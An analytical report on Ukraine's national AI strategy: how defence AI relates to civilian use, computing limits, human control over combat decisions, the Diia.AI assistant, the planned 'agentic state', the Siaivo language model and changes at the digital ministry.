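Under the ministry's draft AI Strategy, AI is to develop first in security and defence, then in public administration, education, health, energy and agriculture, and finally as an export industry. Each stage is meant to build on the results of the one before. The defence stage is supposed to provide civilian AI with practical skills, computing power and good ways of managing data.

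Ukraine had about 6,100 AI specialists in 2023, most of them working in computer vision and applications close to defence. Experience in training a system to recognise vehicles in poor footage would also help with medical scans or crop monitoring. But the digital ministry concedes that Ukraine has little experience with large language models, AI agents, or running and monitoring AI systems in service, all of which an AI assistant for public services requires. Defence also competes for the same people, and A1 took the ministry's two leading AI officials.

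Computing is the weakest premise. After four years of war, the ministry puts Ukraine's total capacity for AI at 0.1 petaflops, or 100 trillion operations a second. A single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, has a rated peak of about three times that at the same precision. The figure surely leaves out a good deal of equipment, but it is no evidence that military work has built computing power for others to use. Only about 50 of Nvidia's later H100 chips would meet the 2030 target of 50 petaflops. The war has also damaged the power supply that data centres need and led Ukraine to move critical government data abroad, to Microsoft's cloud. Defence work may still help, because the ministry wants research on AI that runs on small, energy-efficient devices, which would be useful during power cuts.

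Data practice offers the ministry better support. Ukrainians used Delta to bring many incompatible sources into one system, and Avengers Labs lets outsiders train AI on footage without taking it away. A similar arrangement might suit Ukraine's electronic health system, which holds more than 5 billion records on over 34 million patients. However, military data are rarely useful for civilian work, since images of tanks do not help an official assess a benefit claim. Despite the military experience, the ministry reports that state bodies still manage data in fragmented ways, often document them poorly, and face legal uncertainty about using them to train AI.

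The order of events also weakens the argument. CSIS traces Ukraine's military software to a civilian IT industry whose workers volunteered after 2014, so skills first moved from civilian work to defence. Diia.AI reached the public in 2025, before defence AI had matured, and according to the Atlantic Council it used a Google model.

The war may also have helped civilian AI by creating demand for it. Ukraine's chief AI official told Euronews in *Az oroszokkal vívott háború gyorsítja az MI bevezetését Ukrajnában* (2026) that the need to keep essential public services running had sped up the adoption of AI. If so, civilian AI could grow without first receiving skills and equipment from the military.

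### Human control, the law of war and private suppliers

Kirichenko notes growing concern about machines making life-or-death decisions. Ukraine's answer, for practical as well as moral reasons, is to keep a person "in the loop" to approve decisions in combat. In an interview with Nover for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who previously worked at Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes human control as a safeguard against recognition errors.

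The officials responsible for the principle are also putting pressure on it. Fedorov wanted A1 to help carry out combat missions "with minimal human involvement", according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's defense minister outlines key priorities for A1 Defense AI Center*. Tsvok told Hunder that AI could eventually outpace people. An officer who must approve recommendations faster than anyone can check them has only formal control over the decision.

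Tsvok replies that Ukraine faces a larger enemy and has little choice. He told AP (2026) that AI was "about our survival" and was already reducing risks to soldiers. This is a strong argument for using AI to find targets, plan supplies or replace soldiers in dangerous places. It is a weaker argument for removing the person who approves a strike, since a faster system that mistakes friendly troops or civilians for the enemy does not help Ukraine survive.

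The law of war already applies to Ukraine's military AI. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also requires Ukraine to review whether new weapons would be lawful. Defenders of the ministry's light approach can therefore argue that military AI is bound by law even though Ukraine has no AI law. But someone still has to apply those rules to software that changes every few weeks. CSIS cites the government's refusal to regulate military AI as one reason developers could move so fast. The ministry now plans to require a safety assessment before state AI projects begin, but has not said whether the assessment would test compliance with the law of war.

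Face recognition raised the same issue early. In March 2022 Albert Fox Cahn, an American privacy campaigner, warned that a false match at a checkpoint or in battle could kill a civilian. Clearview's chief executive answered that officials should never rely on his software alone to identify someone, but a company cannot enforce that advice at a checkpoint.

Ukraine's dependence on private suppliers gives their owners some say in the war. Musk confirmed in 2023 that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink around Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Sampson finds Palantir's role partly opaque and argues that the press has examined it too little. Ukraine's best justification for this dependence is that in 2022 it had no equivalent systems and no time to build them.

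Since then it has gained bargaining power because foreign companies want its combat data. Mukhina reports that under the British agreement, the footage stays inside Ukraine's protected system. This limits leaks but does not keep all the value in Ukraine. Denmark joined Avengers Labs to strengthen its own defence, so it presumably expects to use the AI it trains there.

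## The "agentic state" and a Ukrainian AI model

In 2025 the ministry began presenting AI as the way government should work. Fedorov told the IT Arena technology conference that a "digital state" was no longer enough, according to The Record's *Ukraine's digital chief pushes for AI-first state amid war and cyberthreats*. He described AI as an "autonomous agent" that would shape government, education and the battlefield. The ministry calls its version of this idea the "agentic state" and wants to run it on a Ukrainian language model and Ukrainian computers.

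### From a committee to an AI centre

The change began with the WINWIN Strategy, Ukraine's plan for digital innovation to 2030, which the cabinet approved on 31 December 2024. Its 14 priority fields include AI, defence technology, semiconductors and farming technology. The strategy also went beyond promoting AI as an industry. Item 68 of its action plan for 2025–2027 provided for an AI Centre of Excellence, which would study the best AI products and put them to use in government.

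The ministry planned the centre with support from the British government and the consultancy Deloitte, and opened it in early 2025. Unlike the AI committee, which could only make recommendations, the centre develops AI services and the computing they need. Roman Kyslyi succeeded Danylo Tsvok as chief AI officer in 2026. In his first interview, with 24 Kanal that June, he argued that Ukraine must not be cautious in developing AI.

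### What makes a state "agentic"

In the draft AI Strategy, the ministry defines an agentic state as a model of public administration that builds AI into administrative and operational processes to automate complex routine tasks. Officials can then concentrate on strategy, political responsibility and decisions. An agentic system is a computer system that interacts with its surroundings with some autonomy, uses tools to reach specific goals, and adapts when its inputs or circumstances change.

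The birth of a child shows how an agentic system differs from older ideas. A chatbot can tell the parents which benefits exist and where to apply. An automatic service of the kind promised in 2019 would pay the benefit as soon as the birth was registered, using a fixed rule and perhaps no AI. An agentic system would start from a parent's message, work out which services apply, fetch the records, ask for a missing bank account number and submit the applications. It could handle unusual requests that a fixed rule would miss, but it could also misunderstand them. Where the registers already show who is entitled to a benefit, the automatic service is better for parents because they don't have to ask.

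The idea also covers work that citizens never see. In August 2026, Ferchuk told parliament's digital committee about an AI tool that compares Ukrainian law with EU law and lists the differences in a table. The tool fits the definition well because it does the tedious part, and a specialist then reviews the table and decides whether the recommendations make sense. The Ministry of Energy and the National Bank were testing it.

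Elsewhere it is harder to separate routine work from decisions. An office may refuse benefits routinely, though each refusal is a serious decision for the family. The Ukrainian word *рішення* can also mean either "solution" or "decision". The ministry's English translation, *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, has "intelligent decision-making" in a heading where its *Operational plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028* has "intelligent solutions". The ministry writes in the strategy that people keep authority over management decisions, but its definition does not specify which individual cases a person must review.

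An agent also needs registers it can use, so the ministry favours "API-first" systems, which let other software access all their functions and data by default. Agents cannot retrieve paper files, and the ministry concedes that many state bodies still run paper and digital processes side by side.

dev.ua has questioned whether the plan would make the state any leaner. It mocked a recommendation to appoint a "Chief AI Data Officer" in every ministry when AI was supposed to reduce the number of civil servants. A few new posts could pay for themselves if they freed many other officials from routine work, but the draft AI Strategy has no target for the amount of official time to be saved.

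### One request to Diia.AI

Diia.AI opened to the public in September 2025. The first service it could complete was an income certificate, which people may need when they apply for a loan or a benefit. A user logs in to the Diia portal and types the request in ordinary language. Google's Gemini, the language model behind the assistant, identifies the service requested. Because the login identifies the user, the portal can request the income data from the tax records. The certificate then arrives in the user's account without an official handling the request.

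The certificate was a sensible place to start because issuing it requires no judgement about whether someone deserves it. Diia already offered it through an ordinary online form, so the AI mainly saved people from finding and filling in the form.

In February 2026, in *A year of AI-driven transformation*, the ministry said people could get advice and fully completed services in the chat. But its draft AI Strategy counts only one portal service using AI in 2026. The ministry aims for 50 in 2028 and 100 in 2030. The 2030 target is less than half of the more than 200 services now on the portal. The target dev.ua reported was more ambitious, with AI agents providing 100% of Diia's services.

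The intermediate target in the English operational plan is 20 services "available through the AI agent" by December 2027. The Ukrainian version drawn up for the cabinet, *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026), requires only that the 20 services use AI systems, so a form with an AI help window might qualify.

Ferchuk wrote in RBC-Ukraine in November 2026 that Diia.AI had helped 3.7 million people in three months, about 15% of Diia's users, or some 40,000 people a day. The figure does not show whether they received a finished service, a correct answer or just a reply, and it may include everyone who used the chat, even those who received wrong advice. Most of them probably asked for information, since there were so few services to complete.

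Completed requests, error rates and the number of users who still had to visit an office would be better measures of the assistant's value. The ministry plans to survey people on whether AI in public services is safe, clear and fair. It wants 75% to give a positive answer by 2028, but has no figure for 2026. It also plans to publish, by December 2027, information about the algorithms used in public services.

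The assistant is unfinished. In August, Ferchuk's team told parliament that the app and the portal still had separate chats, and that the ministry wanted one assistant that would understand requests in both. The ministry was also evaluating AI Builder, a tool for launching services faster on both platforms.

### What the AI is allowed to see

Members of parliament pressed the ministry on privacy at the same meeting. Kira Rudyk asked about Mriia, the state's school app, which uses AI to write tests and find gaps in pupils' knowledge. Parents had asked her how the ministry prevented leaks of their children's data.

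Ferchuk answered that the AI never has access to the whole system, only to an extract checked for personal data. Her deputy, Valeriia Koval, said that Mriia still used Google's AI and that the ministry had not yet moved this work to its own computers. She explained that the AI analyses data without names and that Mriia's internal software then links the results to individual pupils. When another member asked where those results were stored, Ferchuk said that the system met the legal requirements and offered to explain the details separately.

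Removing names is a sound precaution, but it depends on catching every personal detail before the data leave the system. Ferchuk said the ministry was still developing a standard tool for this and wanted to share it with other public services.

Diia.AI poses a harder problem because people can type anything into a chat. Gemini can recognise a request for an income certificate without access to anyone's income data, but a question about a disability benefit may reveal an illness.

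### How Ukrainian is the Ukrainian model?

The ministry wants its own language model partly because the leading models learn mainly from English and a few other widely used languages. It argues that this makes them less accurate and more biased in Ukrainian, and so less suitable for public services. Its political reasons are also plain from the headline it gave a June 2025 interview with Fedorov, "Ukraine's LLM will definitely know whose Crimea it is". In *Why Does Ukraine Need Its Own LLM?*, Fedorov also linked AI to the economy, education and Ukrainian-made weapons.

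The ministry's stated aim for "sovereign AI" is "strategic autonomy", the ability to deploy, adapt and manage AI according to national priorities and security needs. This does not require Ukraine to make everything itself. Ukraine is closer to this autonomy in some parts of the project than in others.

Ukraine's national language model, which Diia users named Siaivo ("radiance") in March 2026, is an adaptation of Google's Gemma 3. Google publishes Gemma's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so Ukraine can run a copy on its own machines that Google cannot switch off. But Google's terms of use apply to models built on Gemma 3, and Ukraine had no say in the base model's initial training. The project also relies on Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, according to Total Telecom.

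The developers are adapting Gemma, starting with improvements to its tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model to process. According to dev.ua, a tokenizer better suited to Ukrainian reduces errors and computing costs. The developers then train the model further on Ukrainian texts and write tests to guide its final adjustment.

InternetUA reported in August that the team was collecting and checking texts from about 90 state bodies, universities, media and other institutions. The state archives alone had provided more than 10 terabytes, some of which still needed digitising. More than 70 experts were to assess the model's language, its knowledge of culture, history and science, and its handling of ethics and law.

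The government was slower to set rules for sharing such data. On 11 November 2026 the cabinet gave the ministry three months to create a national collection of Ukrainian data for training language models, according to InternetUA. State bodies must hand over anonymised data within a month of a request. Developers can apply for access unless they are under sanctions or have specified ties to Russia or Belarus. The collection will probably come too late for the first version of Siaivo, which the ministry planned to finish in December, but it could help later versions and other developers.

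Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator and part of the telecoms group VEON, is paying for the model and leading its development, and will then transfer it to the state, with no public budget money used at this stage, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*. Ferchuk's team told parliament that the state would own all the rights. This is a good deal for a ministry short of money, but it gives a private company most of the control over the schedule. The state would also have to pay for updates if Kyivstar stopped funding them.

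Kyivstar told dev.ua that it would use American chips, Nvidia's A100 or H100 for the first stage of training and H100 or H200 for the final model, although dev.ua noted that it was not yet known where this computing power would come from. The ministry evidently understands the risk of losing access to such chips, as it wants diplomats to follow partners' export controls and keep Ukraine off any list of countries that cannot buy advanced AI equipment.

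Ukraine stands to gain the most control from hosting. The OECD's entry *AI Factory* (2026) says the ministry's planned data centre, the AI Factory, is meant to process and store critical data only inside the country. According to razomua.media's *Kyivstar and the Ministry of Digital Transformation to launch national LLM*, the centre would also use Nvidia equipment. Mezha's *AI Factory* lists Diia's assistant among the first services the centre should run, followed by an AI tutor in Mriia.

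By August 2026 the ministry had installed equipment and begun comparing models in commercial clouds with models on its own machines. The AI Factory is due to be fully operational in December 2028. Only 15% of state bodies are supposed to have access to sovereign AI infrastructure that year, and all are supposed to have it in 2030.

In July 2026 ZN.ua, citing Reuters, reported that the ministry would prefer models that run on Ukrainian servers and that their suppliers cannot control remotely. This preference may matter more for the security of citizens' data than whether the model is Ukrainian, since even a Ukrainian model would send the data abroad if it ran in a foreign cloud. A foreign model running on a server in Kyiv can keep the data in Ukraine.

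### A model that keeps slipping

The ministry and Kyivstar signed their agreement in June 2025 and planned a first version by that December. They then promised a public test for late spring 2026. Ekonomichna Pravda reported in June that this deadline had passed too, and gave November as the new date. By August the ministry aimed to finish a test version by the end of December and open it to the public in January 2027, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"*.

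The launch was delayed because the team first built a small model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to practise training and testing before paying for a much larger one. This was prudent, since a mistake in the large model would cost far more, but it meant the earlier launch dates were unrealistic.

INSAIT, a Bulgarian AI institute, has already released Ukrainian models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, also based on Gemma 3, along with a free public chat. The ministry had cited an earlier INSAIT model as evidence that Gemma worked well in Ukrainian. Because a capable Ukrainian version of Gemma exists, the case for Siaivo will have to rest on its state data, its Ukrainian testing or the state's control over it.

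Ferchuk told parliament that the model should eventually be public, but that the ministry would decide in January whether to open it to everyone at once or require people to apply for access.

### "Top three by 2030"

The ministry has stated its largest ambition in several ways. In January 2026, in *AI agents, WIN-WIN partnerships and a homegrown LLM*, Tsvok said that Ukraine should be among the world's top three AI countries by 2030 and that this was realistic. When the ministry published its draft strategy on 30 March, the announcement, *The Path to AI Development by 2030*, gave the goal as a top-three place in AI adoption and in developing AI for the public sector. The draft's vision is less exact. Ukraine would become "one of the world's leaders", with leading positions in government and defence, and rank in the top ten for digital transformation in fields such as education, health and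 energy.

The narrow version is the most plausible because the state already has a strong base in online services. In 2024 the UN ranked Ukraine fifth for online services and first for consulting citizens electronically. But good online services alone do not make a country a leader in AI, and Ukraine was still 41st in Oxford Insights' ranking in 2025.

The weaknesses the ministry itself lists make a place in the top three very unlikely for the economy as a whole. Ukraine spends about 0.3% of its GDP on research and development, compared with 2.3% in the EU. It lacks data engineers and reliable electricity, is losing skilled people, and depends on foreign cloud services. The ministry wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from about 5% to 75% in four years. But its 2030 target for private investment in AI computing and data centres is 750 million hryvnias, less than Brave1 gave out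 in grants in Ferchuk's first 100 days.

Individuals are well ahead of companies in using AI. In surveys cited in the draft, 42% of adults reported using AI tools in 2025, and 70% of children aged 10 to 17 had some experience with AI. But the ministry calls public trust in AI "moderate and fragile". People worried about surveillance and losing their jobs, and were more supportive of AI that made government more open or helped fight corruption.

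That would make anti-corruption work a natural early use. The English operational plan included an AI system to look for corruption in public procurement by June 2028 and a pilot of GovCopilot, an assistant for civil servants, by December 2026. Neither appears in the corresponding section of the Ukrainian version.

The cabinet had not approved the strategy by 20 August 2026, when Ferchuk told parliament that the ministry was still developing it. The Ukrainian text prepared for approval has blank spaces for the date and number of the cabinet's order.

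### Three ministers in one year

Oleksandr Borniakov, who had worked on Ukraine's digital reforms from the start, became acting minister after Fedorov moved to defence in January 2026. Digital State UA's *From Digital State to Agentic State* reports that he made the agentic state his goal in his first interview in the job. The draft AI Strategy, the naming of Siaivo and Kyslyi's arrival all came while he was in charge, but parliament never confirmed him as minister.

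In July parliament appointed a new government, and Fedorov lost his post at the Ministry of Defence. Oksana Ferchuk became digital minister on 16 July. She told Ekonomichna Pravda that the offer had come from several sides but would not name them. Fedorov had said that nobody discussed her appointment with him, and parliament's digital committee complained that nobody had sought its agreement. Ekonomichna Pravda called the appointment a test of the institution's maturity.

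Ferchuk kept Borniakov's deputies and the ministry's existing strategy, as well as the agentic state, Siaivo and the AI Factory. In November she named sovereign AI as one of the main directions for the ministry's next stage. But she set a later date for Siaivo, wants to merge Diia's assistants, and spoke to parliament of "one of the top places" in world rankings instead of the top three. She also chose an earlier date for assessing the ministry's AI work, saying she would judge it by Ukraine's position at the end of 2027.
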